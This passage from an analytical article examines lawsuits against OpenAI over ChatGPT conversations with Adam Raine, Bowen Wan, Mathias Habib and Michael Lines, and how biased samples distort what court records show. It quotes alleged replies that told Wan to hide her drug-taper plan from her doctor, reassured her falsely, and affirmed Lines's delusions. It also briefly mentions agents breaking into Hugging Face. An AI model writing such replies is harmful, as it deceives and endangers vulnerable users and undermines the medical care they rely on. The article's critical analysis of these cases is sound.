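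The lawyers say ChatGPT's replies to Adam followed the February 2025 rules exactly, because it acknowledged his feelings, reassured him and kept him talking. But in the same passage of those rules, OpenAI told ChatGPT not to normalize harmful behavior or pretend to know what a user is going through. ChatGPT broke the first instruction when it told Adam that he did not owe his parents his survival, and the second when it claimed to have "seen it all".

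If so, OpenAI's training had failed to make the model follow the company's rules, which is a different fault from writing bad rules. It may also be easier for the family to prove, because their lawyers could put the company's own standard beside the chat log and ask an engineer to explain the difference.

### Was engagement the reason?

The published rules do not show that OpenAI changed them to keep people using ChatGPT. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI (2025) lists its aims as empowering users, preventing serious harm, and protecting itself from legal and reputational damage. But a company would be unlikely to publish engagement as an aim even if it were one, so its absence from the list doesn't rule it out.

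The lawyers cite no internal document for their claim that OpenAI came to see refusals as an obstacle to users' dependence on ChatGPT. They also allege, but only "on information and belief", that internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises after May 2024. In the next paragraph, they refer to OpenAI's "internal data showing a brewing crisis" without that qualification.

They rely partly on timing. Adam's daily use of ChatGPT rose from under an hour in December 2024 to nearly four hours in March 2025. But his history alone can't show the effect of a rule change, because he was getting worse that winter and might have talked to ChatGPT more under any rules. OpenAI could compare many users' behavior before and after a change, which would be far better evidence than Adam's log.

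The lawyers quote former OpenAI employees. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team and resigned days after GPT-4o's launch, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described safety work as "rushed and not very solid". An unnamed employee said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. Leike resigned almost a year before Adam died, so his reasons had nothing to do with the suit. But his team worked on preventing catastrophic harm from AI, and the lawyers quote no former employee on how ChatGPT treated suicidal users. The remarks support the claim that OpenAI hurried the launch more than the claim that it changed its self-harm rules to increase engagement.

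The lawyers also give two explanations that are hard to reconcile. They present OpenAI's August 2025 post, about safeguards that weaken in long conversations, as an admission that it had hidden a defect. Later they call the same explanation "a distraction" from the removal of the refusal rule. Adam's full log could help decide between them. ChatGPT's replies early in a conversation should be much safer than its later ones if weakening safeguards were the main cause, but about as bad if the rule change was. The lawyers say that ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange, which favors the rule change, but they don't say how often.

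In the reported arguments from its November 2025 answer, OpenAI did not address the rule changes one by one. When it made the February revision, the company said in an update to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that the revision supported intellectual freedom while "ensuring that guardrails remain in place". The surviving ban on encouraging self-harm supports that claim. Altman, by then a defendant in the suit, also denied the alleged motive in October 2025, when he wrote that ChatGPT would act like a friend for users who wanted it, "not because we are usage-maxxing".

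A flat refusal also may not have been safer. The lawyers cite a September 2025 open letter in which clinicians recommended that, when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT say that it isn't human and can't provide the support they need, and direct them to someone they trust or to the 988 line. That is firmer than OpenAI's instruction to let users feel heard, and much more useful than "I can't answer that", the sample refusal in the 2022 guidelines.

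OpenAI described further safeguards in a document from October 2025. It says it sends conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. For users under 18, it says the model takes extra care with self-harm and with requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior. ChatGPT's alleged advice that Adam keep his feelings from his mother would seem to call for that kind of care. California generally bars plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court has held that this bar does not apply to strict product liability. The new safeguards may therefore help the family with a strict product liability claim but not with a negligence claim.

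So far, the evidence supports a weaker version of the family's claim. OpenAI did decide that ChatGPT should stay in conversations about suicide, and by February 2025 it stated this instruction without exceptions. It kept its ban on helping with suicide. The claim that OpenAI made these choices to increase engagement is still an allegation.

### What OpenAI asked of the family

Plaintiffs also have to hand over evidence. OpenAI asked the Raine family for all documents about memorial services for Adam, including videos, photographs, eulogies, guestbooks and lists of attendees. According to Futurism's *Blinking in Disbelief*, the Financial Times saw the request, and the family's lawyers called it "unusual" and "intentional harassment".

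Above the Law's *OpenAI Asks Grieving Family For Funeral Guest List, Pictures, Videos* acknowledges that contacting people who were close to Adam makes sense if the family's suit depends on ChatGPT having isolated him. But it questions whether a memorial service is a proper place to look for them, since there are other ways to find out how isolated he was.

A guestbook is a list of possible witnesses, but it mixes close friends with neighbors and distant relatives. Eulogies are weak evidence of how someone was doing, because few speakers at a funeral dwell on the warning signs they missed. OpenAI could ask the family to name Adam's closest friends and then question those friends under oath. A judge can limit requests that cause more distress or expense than they are worth.

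Requests for Adam's medical and school records would be easier to defend, because those records could be used to check what he told ChatGPT about his earlier suicidal thoughts. The family may find such requests painful, but their claim that ChatGPT caused his death makes his earlier health relevant.

### Florida's suit and the eight that followed

State attorneys general can sue without representing anyone who was hurt, and they bring different claims. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 in what he called the first such suit by a state. The claims include product liability, but consumer protection law is central, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, because Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while concealing its risks.

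To prove deception, a state compares what a company told the public with what was true or what the company knew. It usually doesn't have to show that a particular conversation caused a death. Internal records could therefore matter more in these suits than any chat log. According to Fortune (2026), Uthmeier told reporters that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. If his office has warnings that the public hasn't seen, they may be its best evidence. But he may mean former employees' remarks that the Raine family had already quoted, in which case his suit adds little on that point.

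Florida prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reviewing the chat logs of Phoenix Ikner, the man charged with the Florida State University shooting, according to the Florida Attorney General. The logs may give the state new evidence, because an investigator with the whole log can look for passages that no private lawyer has quoted. But the decision to investigate is not a finding about what ChatGPT did, and OpenAI denies that its products are connected to the allegations, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

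PPC Land reports that Florida's complaint also quotes an internal note from 2017 about whether to "just flip to a for-profit". The note probably came from Musk's litigation, which had already made diary entries public. It may help show that money influenced OpenAI's leaders, but it predates ChatGPT by five years.

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. They accuse OpenAI of deceiving consumers and allege that ChatGPT encourages paranoia, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, according to the Associated Press's *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). The states also want to bar OpenAI from developing AI that can improve itself unless the company can ensure that such models share human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI,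 claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which relays a Reuters story.

The table sorts the main material in the nine suits by where it appears to have come from.

| Material | Apparent origin | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ikner's chat logs (Florida) | A criminal case | Possibly new evidence about one user |
| The 2017 note (Florida) | Probably Musk's suit | An internal record about money, not safety |
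| Deaths blamed on ChatGPT | Private lawsuits | Repeats untested allegations |
| Warnings from insiders | Largely public statements, it seems | Little, unless a state has unpublished ones |
| Agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face | OpenAI's own reports | An admission about a different kind of failure |
| Age ratings and safety claims | OpenAI's marketing | Already public, but central to the deception claims |

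California's attorney general went further in his November suit by using what OpenAI had told his office. A subpoena for OpenAI's tests on suicidal users could help the families more than all the repeated allegations in the October suits.

### Shared text and OpenAI's reply

Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight October complaints share the same counsel and contain large identical passages. Outside lawyers may have written much of the text, since PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues* reports that at least six states had earlier used outside firms in suits against technology companies.

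A passage that appears in every complaint counts as one source, as with the seven private suits of November 2025. If a lawyer misread a chat when writing the shared draft, all eight complaints could repeat the mistake. The attorneys general come from both parties, which may show broad political support for the suits but doesn't make a copied passage more accurate.

The passages that differ between the state complaints deserve more attention, though they differ more in law than in evidence. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, Montana sues under its privacy law, and Nebraska invokes a state law on the design of online services for children. A complaint would add a new source if it quoted a state resident's chat log that no private plaintiff had quoted.

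Lawsuits can also repeat one another's allegations. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) notes that the state suits refer to the families' wrongful-death cases. If a family later cites the states' complaints as support, the original allegation will seem to have been confirmed. A reader can avoid this mistake by tracing each claim to the first person who could have known it, such as the user who saved the chat or the employee who attended the meeting.

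The suits are more independent as legal cases than as evidence. Nine state courts, counting Florida's, may now consider many of the same claims. One judge could seal a document that another makes public, or dismiss a claim that another allows to proceed.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told The Verge that the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving its safeguards, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, according to Mint. He acknowledged that no system is perfect. The company also said it would work with the states on "realistic" AI policies. Better safeguards in October 2026 may protect users after that, but the states are suing over what OpenAI told the public earlier, and Pusateri's remarks don't address whether those statements were true.

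## Two deaths in 2026 and the question of newer models

OpenAI often responds to a new lawsuit by saying that the conversation took place on an older version of ChatGPT. Most of the suits do involve GPT-4o, which OpenAI has withdrawn from ChatGPT, so the court record may mainly describe that model's faults. Other models share some of those faults. In the published chats, Character.AI's characters, which ran on another company's model, also urged on a suicidal boy when he spoke in metaphor. *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Google faces a similar suit over its Gemini chatbot.

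It is harder to say whether OpenAI's own later models behave better. Two suits from October 2026 bear on this, because Bowen Wan died the day before GPT-4o left ChatGPT and Mathias Habib died more than two months afterward.

### Bowen Wan

Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had had epilepsy since age 14. Amazon told her in November 2025 that her job would end. She worried that lamotrigine, her anti-seizure drug, was affecting her speech and would count against her in interviews. Her parents' lawyers allege that in January 2026 GPT-4o wrote her a day-by-day schedule, which no doctor had approved, for cutting the dose to zero in about 25 days. She died on or about 12 February. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Her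 parents sued on 27 October.

Before a medical appointment, ChatGPT allegedly told Wan, "Do not mention Lam reduction plan." She then declined a blood test that could have measured her drug level, and the lawyers say ChatGPT praised her for it. When she wrote that she felt "a little scared", it allegedly replied, "You have absolutely no need to worry." IBTimes UK's *Don't Tell Your Doctor* quotes both replies. ChatGPT also attributed her doctors' advice to "risk aversion", according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026).

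As in the Raine case, the quotations leave out some of ChatGPT's better replies. Bored Panda's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* reports that ChatGPT at first recommended consulting her doctor. Bored Panda is a weak source, but City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* also suggests that the replies were mixed, since it reports that ChatGPT encouraged secrecy only "at times".

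Sycophancy explains part of this, since Wan already suspected that the drug was hurting her speech and ChatGPT allegedly encouraged the idea. It explains the reassurances less well, because a model that merely agreed with her would also have agreed with her fears. Perhaps ChatGPT kept to the plan because the plan was already in the conversation, or perhaps she asked to be reassured; her own messages would show which.

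New York Times journalists reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT, so in this case people other than the parties' lawyers have examined the log. They counted at least 158 occasions on which she expressed concern about reducing the drug, or about six a day if all of them fell within the 25-day schedule. This is strong evidence that ChatGPT had many chances to send her to a doctor. But the published count does not show how often ChatGPT urged her to get help and how often it told her to carry on.

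The case also includes evidence that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a chat, because a laboratory test after her death found lamotrigine at about one-fifth of the lower end of the usual therapeutic range. That fits the claim that she had followed the schedule. Her parents still have to show that she would have kept taking the drug if ChatGPT hadn't helped her stop. They will also need a medical expert to explain how much stopping raised her risk, because people who take their medication also die this way. Her neurologist told the Times that advising her to stop a drug that was working would have been malpractice.

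### Copyright and medical advice

The lawyers base part of their case on how OpenAI ranks the rules in its Model Spec. According to IBTimes UK, users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, while the guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI could have given patients the protection it gave publishers. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," they write. The Raine family's lawyers had already made a similar comparison between copyright and self-harm.

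The ranking is weaker evidence of OpenAI's priorities than it looks, because OpenAI can have good reasons to allow exceptions to a rule. A company that builds a tool for pharmacists needs a model that will discuss how to reduce a dose. But Wan was a patient. If a patient could set the medical rule aside just by asking, the rule was least likely to protect patients who were eager for permission.

It is also unclear whether the ranking made any difference to her, because guidance with lower authority still applies until someone overrides it. If Wan never asked ChatGPT to ignore the rule, the model broke a rule that applied, and the fault lies in how OpenAI trained it. The lawyers' argument would be much stronger if the log showed that she asked for an exception and got one.

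The danger was also easier to detect here than in a veiled hint of suicide, because the conversation named an anti-seizure drug and included a dosing schedule that ended at zero. But a complete ban on prescription guidance could stop ChatGPT from telling someone not to skip a dose, and OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask it about health and wellness every week. A narrower rule would forbid ChatGPT from writing a plan for stopping a prescribed drug without the prescriber's involvement.

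### "A model since discontinued"

OpenAI's spokesperson said that Wan had used a model the company has since discontinued. That is true, but OpenAI still offered the model when she died. It had announced on 29 January, when she would have been roughly halfway through the schedule, that it would retire the model.

OpenAI had also retired GPT-4o in August 2025, then brought it back within days after users protested, according to Futurism's *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model* (2026). If it had stayed retired, Wan would have had to ask a different model in January. That model might have given her the same advice, but the discontinuation is a poor defense because OpenAI had already reversed it once.

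The withdrawal does little to weaken the parents' claim for damages, which concerns the product their daughter used. It matters more to their request for court-ordered safeguards on medical advice, because a judge asked to change ChatGPT will want to know how the current version behaves, which Wan's log can't show.

OpenAI tried to keep part of GPT-4o's appeal in its newer models. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, it wrote that feedback from users who preferred that model's "conversational style and warmth" had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A model can be warm without being sycophantic, and it can disagree with users kindly. But plaintiffs blame the same appeal for users' dependence on GPT-4o.

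### Mathias Habib

Mathias Habib used ChatGPT for nearly three years to ask about homework, cameras, hiking routes and classic cars, according to his family. In January 2026 he decided to read the *Meditations* of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, a Stoic, and first asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism, a philosophy of self-control and acceptance, was a cult. His parents allege that over the next three months it steered him toward Nietzsche, existentialism and nihilism, the view that life has no meaning or value. At about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and he died on 22 April. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives this chronology.

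Neither LBCI nor his lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), in their announcement of the suit, name the model he used. The lawyers expect the suit to join the coordinated proceeding, which they describe as concerning "GPT-4o's design and deployment", but the replies that his parents blame most probably came from a newer model. By 30 March, GPT-4o had been gone from ChatGPT for more than six weeks. OpenAI had by then introduced GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT jugé “trop robotique”*. He may have used GPT-4o in January. The account's data should show which model wrote each reply.

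The lawyers say that ChatGPT led Mathias "unprompted" into philosophical conversations. The family's own account partly contradicts this, because he chose the book and asked the first question. In Alsumaria's *دعوى قضائية.. عائلة لبنانية تتهم ChatGPT بالمساهمة في وفاة ابنها*, his father claims more narrowly that ChatGPT widened the discussion by raising new questions and suggesting further lines of thought. This is plausible. TechRadar reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to reduce teasing offers at the end of replies, and such offers could keep a conversation going. To test the father's claim, someone would have to check in the log whether Mathias or ChatGPT mentioned each philosopher first.

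Even then, a list of philosophers wouldn't show whether the conversation was leading toward suicide. Albert Camus, whom the boy's father names, argued against suicide, while the ancient Stoics sometimes defended it. A reply that sounds like approval might therefore have been a summary of the Stoics' views, but such a summary could still be dangerous for a 15-year-old who had asked about his own death.

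The most serious allegation is that on 30 March ChatGPT replied "that's actual freedom" six minutes after the question, according to the complaint as reported in Khaberni's *عائلة لبنانية تقاضي OPEN AI*. Chatbots usually answer within seconds, so there was time for several more messages in between, and "that" may refer to one of them. The messages between 2:10 and 2:16 would show whether ChatGPT was responding directly to the question. If it was, the line is among the worst in any of these suits.

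The family also says that on the night he died, ChatGPT helped him schedule an Instagram post to appear after his death. The post made them suspect the chats. Scheduling a post is an ordinary request, so the significance of ChatGPT's help depends on whether he had told it why he wanted the post scheduled.

### Checking the claim that he had not been ill

Tech Justice Law describes Mathias as a healthy boy with "no history of mental health issues" and says that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. This account makes ChatGPT look like the main thing that had changed in his life. But a boy can be ill without a diagnosis, and he can hide his distress from his parents. According to Alsumaria, the family noticed no clear signs, a more modest claim that they are well placed to make.

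The public knows about the police finding mainly through the family and their lawyers. In a statement carried by LBCI's *عائلة ماتياس حبيب تقاضي OpenAI بتهمة التسبب بوفاته*, the family says investigators identified prolonged exposure to philosophical ideas from AI as a contributing factor. Checking that finding would require the police report, including whom the officers interviewed and whether a clinician took part. Reading the chats can show officers what Mathias discussed, but not how much it contributed to his death.

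Medical and school records would show whether anyone had been worried about him before January 2026. His friends may know things his parents don't, and his messages to those friends could be compared with what he wrote to ChatGPT in the same weeks. Psychiatrists sometimes carry out a "psychological autopsy", interviewing people who knew the dead person and reviewing the records to reconstruct his state of mind. The method's weakness is that everyone they interview already knows how he died.

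The older chats may be the best source, because Mathias wrote them before anyone was looking for a cause. Nearly three years of conversations would support his parents' account if they covered only everyday subjects such as homework and cars. If he had mentioned despair in 2024, OpenAI would probably cite it, as it cited Adam Raine's statements about his past.

### From death to filing

Sam Nelson, a college student, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025 after following ChatGPT's advice, according to Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reported that his parents sued OpenAI almost a year later. The table lists his case with three others.

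| User | Death | Complaint | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 11 April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 137 days |
| Mathias Habib | 22 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 175 days |
| Bowen Wan | About 12 February 2026 | 27 October 2026 | 257 days |
| Sam Nelson | 31 May 2025 | 12 May 2026 | 346 days |

The delay is even longer when measured from the conversations. Mathias asked his question 198 days before his parents sued. In Wan's case, the Times found that as early as May 2025, about 17 months before the complaint, ChatGPT had advised her to secretly take less of an antidepressant.

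These delays make lawsuits a poor guide to current models. Suppose OpenAI had released a model on 1 September 2026 and a user had died that day. With delays like those in the table, the family would sue between mid-January and mid-August 2027, so a lack of suits over that model in December 2026 would not show that it was safe. Epidemiologists have the same problem when doctors report a disease late, because the most recent weeks appear to have fewer cases than they did.

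The true delays are probably longer than those in the table, which can include only families who have already sued. California generally allows two years for a wrongful death claim, so families could have until early 2028 to sue over deaths in early 2026.

OpenAI can also say truthfully in almost any new case that the user had an older version of ChatGPT, because it replaces its models faster than families sue. It released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-5.4 by the following March. The company gave this reply in June 2026, when a Canadian mother, Kristie Carrier, sued over her daughter's death. The reply is a good reason not to treat an old chat log as a description of today's ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that the newer model is safer.

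### What OpenAI says it changed

OpenAI says its newer models are better at recognizing when someone may need urgent help, and that it has worked with clinicians on its responses. Hamit reports that the company also says it trains its models to direct people who say they intend to harm themselves to real-world support. According to Thubron, OpenAI stopped letting ChatGPT discuss suicide with users under 18 after the Raine suit, but relaxed some restrictions on mental health a month later.

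The Habib case could show whether the rule for minors worked. His family says ChatGPT recorded his age but continued the conversations. If the log confirms this, the safeguard failed months after OpenAI introduced it. One possible reason, though hardly an excuse, is that ChatGPT had his age in its memory while a separate system treated the account as an adult's.

Not every change since then has been toward more caution. In March 2026 OpenAI toned down phrases such as "take a breath" in GPT-5.3 Instant after users complained that ChatGPT treated them as if they were panicking, according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*. The complaints were reasonable, and the change doesn't show that the model handled real emergencies any worse. But OpenAI faces pressure from users to intervene less and from bereaved families to intervene more.

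Outsiders have tested at least one of the newer safeguards, the ChatGPT for Teens feature, which was new in August 2026, four months after Mathias died. Tangermann (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure*, judged from early impressions that it was unlikely to improve matters much. Common Sense Media then tested it extensively and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The group campaigns on children's safety and is not neutral, but its test is more recent than any chat logs in these suits, and OpenAI did not conduct it.

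A failing grade still doesn't show whether the newer product is better or worse than GPT-4o. To find out, testers would have to give both the same conversations, as researchers do when they compare models. For example, a tester could cut off Wan's log at the message where she says she is a little scared and have a newer model write the next reply. GPT-4o's earlier reassurances would still be in the conversation and might influence that reply, so the tester should also ask the newer model her questions from the beginning.

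## Why chats that lead to lawsuits are a skewed sample

The suits against OpenAI and Character.AI show what chatbots wrote to a few dozen people during severe personal crises. Those people are not typical users, or even typical users in distress. A conversation usually becomes public only if it ends badly, the log survives, someone finds it, and a lawyer thinks a case based on it can win. This creates a selection effect, because the conversations we see are not a random sample of all conversations.

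### From a conversation to a complaint

Most suits follow a death or a near-death. Four of the seven users in the November 2025 suits died by suicide (Fortune, 2025). Yet for each adult who dies by suicide, more than 20 others may attempt it, according to the World Health Organization's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*. If ChatGPT users follow that pattern, far more of them survive an attempt than die, but few survivors have sued. One who did is Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian who nearly died in late March 2025. His complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, quotes his own log.

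Suits over medical advice also tend to involve serious harm. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's health advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. A chatbot that flatters someone into quitting a job or quarreling with a friend has also misbehaved, but that person has little to sue over.

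The log also has to survive. Amaurie Lacey's father sued even though his son had deleted nearly all of his chats, but another family might never learn that they had anything to sue over. Long logs are especially useful to lawyers because they can contain several terrible replies even if the model rarely fails. Suppose a model writes one indefensible reply in every 10,000, and its errors are independent of each other. A log with 200 replies has about a 2 percent chance of containing one, while a log with 100,000 replies will contain about ten. Bowen Wan and ChatGPT exchanged more than 270,000 messages. The court record therefore overrepresents people who used a chatbot for hours a day. Real errors tend to cluster, because a bad reply stays in the conversation and influences the next one.

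Before chats can lead to a lawsuit, someone has to find them. Parents who live with a teenager and can reset his password will find it easy to search his chats. If a man lived alone and had lost touch with his relatives, perhaps nobody will search his phone, though his loneliness may have made him more dependent on a chatbot. Users in the lawsuits are therefore more likely than other harmed users to have had close families. Isolation is also easier to see in their cases, because a family that barely knew the user couldn't testify that he had withdrawn.

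Next, a lawyer has to take the case. Injury lawyers in the United States usually work for a share of the money recovered, often a third, and pay the expenses in advance. A third of a $60,000 claim is $20,000, which probably wouldn't cover the expert witnesses in a case about how a company trained a language model. Clear misbehavior that did little damage therefore rarely gets to court. Temperament also affects who sues. Eisenberg and Farber, in *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, assume that individuals differ more than corporations in how readily they sue. A family that dreads publicity about a suicide may never call a lawyer.

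A few organizations choose many of the cases that are filed. The law firm Edelson advertises that it represents more families in AI harm cases than any other firm in the world, and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits in a single press release that October. A suit costs these groups less to prepare if it resembles their last one. The Lines complaint appears to reuse wording from a death case, since it accuses OpenAI of conduct that caused "fatal injury" in California, although Lines is alive.

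Lawyers may also know of many more cases than they have filed. In July 2026, they told the San Francisco judge that the number of suits, then about two dozen, could soon reach 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

The harm has to fit a claim that courts recognize. A failure-to-warn claim, for instance, depends on which risks the company knew about. Judge Seeborg observed that OpenAI may have known different things about self-harm and about harm to others, Daily Journal reported. A new kind of harm is therefore harder to sue over than one OpenAI has already heard about, and each suicide case makes the next one easier to bring because it helps show that the company had notice.

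The suit then has to reach a public court. If a chatbot's terms of use send disputes to arbitration, the evidence may stay private. In California, such terms often bind a user who survives but not relatives who sue over their own loss. This is another reason to expect more deaths than near-deaths in the public record.

Most of the world's cases never reach an American court. WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021* reports that 73 percent of suicides occur in low- and middle-income countries. A few foreign families have sued in California, including those who filed seven suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Michigan Public (2026). Mathias Habib's father, who found American lawyers while in Lebanon, is the first plaintiff from the Middle East in the coordinated group, according to The San Francisco Focal. A family without access to American lawyers would probably never appear in the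 record. The published chats are also mostly in English, so they offer little evidence of how ChatGPT responds to distressed people in other languages.

Finally, a company can pay a family not to sue or speak publicly, and outsiders would not know about the deal. Families with the most damaging logs have the most bargaining power, so early settlements could keep some of the worst chats out of public view.

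### The number of suits as a product

These steps can be written as a formula. If *N* is the number of users, *a* the share at risk, *f* the chance that the chatbot fails an at-risk user, and *q* the chance that such a failure ends in a public suit, then the expected number of suits is

*S* = *N* × *a* × *f* × *q*.

The last factor is the product of the chances of passing each later step, given that a case passed the steps before it. People who use court records to learn how a chatbot behaves see *S* when they want to know *f*.

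The table uses an invented example. Chatbot A is popular and fails one at-risk user in a thousand, while Chatbot B has far fewer users and fails one at-risk user in ten. B also deletes old chats after a month, and its terms require arbitration for most disputes.

| Step | Chance for A | Left for A | Chance for B | Left for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the chatbot | | 500,000,000 | | 25,000,000 |
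| Is at risk | 0.2% | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 50,000 |
| Gets a harmful reply | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% | 5,000 |
| Comes to grave harm | 10% | 100 | 10% | 500 |
| Log survives | 80% | 80 | 40% | 200 |
| Someone finds it | 50% | 40 | 50% | 100 |
| A lawyer files a public suit | 25% | 10 | 10% | 10 |

Suppose companies A and B each face ten lawsuits, although B's chatbot fails at-risk users at 100 times the rate of A's. B has one-twentieth as many users, and each of its failures is one-fifth as likely to lead to a suit. Together, these two differences cancel out the gap in failure rates, so the lawsuit counts don't show that B's chatbot behaves worse.

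Dividing the number of suits by the number of users only partly corrects the comparison. B then looks 20 times as bad as A because the calculation still ignores the missing logs and the arbitration clause. Correcting for those too would require estimates of how many logs survive and how many disputes go to arbitration, and companies rarely publish such figures.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. The coordinated ChatGPT cases grew from eight to 33 in about a year. ChatGPT may have become more dangerous, but the number of users also grew by about half, parents learned from the news to check their children's chats, and law firms gained expertise. Families also take months to file, so the suits concern older conversations. The number of suits therefore can't show whether ChatGPT is becoming more or less safe, or whether it is safer than Character.AI's chatbot.

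### How many users would die by suicide anyway

In the invented example, some of the people who were gravely harmed might have been harmed even without a bad reply. This matters a great deal for ChatGPT, which has so many users that many would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The WHO's global suicide rate for 2021 was 8.9 per 100,000 people, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), a summary by the International Association for Suicide Prevention. If ChatGPT's users died at that rate, the number of suicides among them would be

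1,200,000,000 × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 = 106,800 a year.

That is about 2,050 a week. Because the user count covers people active in a given week, roughly that many would die by suicide within a week or so of using ChatGPT. Their conversations with it would have ranged from recipes to their own despair. The lawsuits over deaths are a tiny fraction of this number, so their existence doesn't show that ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide.

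The estimate is rough because the user count comes from OpenAI and one person can have more than one account. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* also reports that ChatGPT passed one billion weekly users only in August 2026. With the 800 million it had in October 2025, closer to the time of most of the deaths in the suits, the same calculation gives about 71,000 a year.

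The suicide rate is even less certain. Only 86 of the 183 countries the WHO covers had death records good enough to use directly. The figure of 8.9 is also age-standardized, which means that statisticians adjusted it to a standard mix of ages to compare countries and years. Dividing the WHO's 727,000 deaths by a world population of about 7.9 billion gives a slightly higher rate, 9.2 per 100,000 people.

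ChatGPT's users also aren't representative of the world's population. Regional suicide rates ran from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, according to Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025). Applying those two rates to 1.2 billion users gives 48,000 to 138,000 suicides a year. Young children lower the world rate because they very rarely die by suicide, but they seldom use ChatGPT, which suggests that the rate among its users is higher. Lonely or depressed people may also be more likely to talk to a chatbot. If so, a high suicide rate among heavy users wouldn't prove that the chatbot had harmed them.

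None of these corrections would bring the number close to zero, so the conclusion stands. But it doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 1 percent, about 1,070 more or fewer people would die each year, and nobody would notice the difference among more than 100,000 deaths.

### A bad reply is misbehavior even if it changed nothing

This estimate should give a company only limited comfort, because it applies to deaths in general and a complaint is about a particular conversation. A pharmacist who gives a dying man the wrong drug has made a mistake even if the man would have died that day anyway. Similarly, a harmful reply in a log is misbehavior whether or not it caused a death.

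Lines's case shows the difference. By his lawyers' account, he had a traumatic brain injury in 2013 and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024. In February 2025 he had a manic episode on a flight, which the pilots diverted to Denver. The religious replies his lawyers quote at length came after that. OpenAI could reasonably argue that he was already seriously ill and might have tried to kill himself without ChatGPT.

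That argument doesn't excuse what ChatGPT wrote. On 1 March Lines told it that he believed he was "the son of man", a biblical title for Jesus, and later worried in the same conversation that he was "in a crazy delusion". According to the complaint, ChatGPT suggested a possible "divine calling" and told him that doubt was "part of the journey". On 22 March he wrote, "This is GPT manipulation", and ChatGPT allegedly tried to persuade him that it was real. The next day it told him, "You're not crazy. You're consecrated." Twice he had begun to suspect the truth, and both times ChatGPT gave him reasons to doubt it. A reader can see that these replies were wrong without knowing how the story ended.

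The dates in the complaint also matter less for this purpose. Lines wrote that he wanted to come home, and ChatGPT, writing as God, answered, "Then come." The complaint's introduction puts this exchange among messages from 28 March, shortly before he tried to kill himself, while its fuller account dates it to 23 March. The reply was reckless on either date, though the five-day difference could affect a jury's view of what caused the attempt.

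A lawsuit can therefore give researchers good evidence about a chatbot even if the plaintiff loses on causation. A verdict for OpenAI on that ground would mean only that the plaintiff had failed to prove that the reply caused the harm. The log still proves that GPT-4o was capable of writing such things to a man in a manic state. But because chats that lead to lawsuits are a skewed sample, we can't tell from it how many other people in that state received similar replies.

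### OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis

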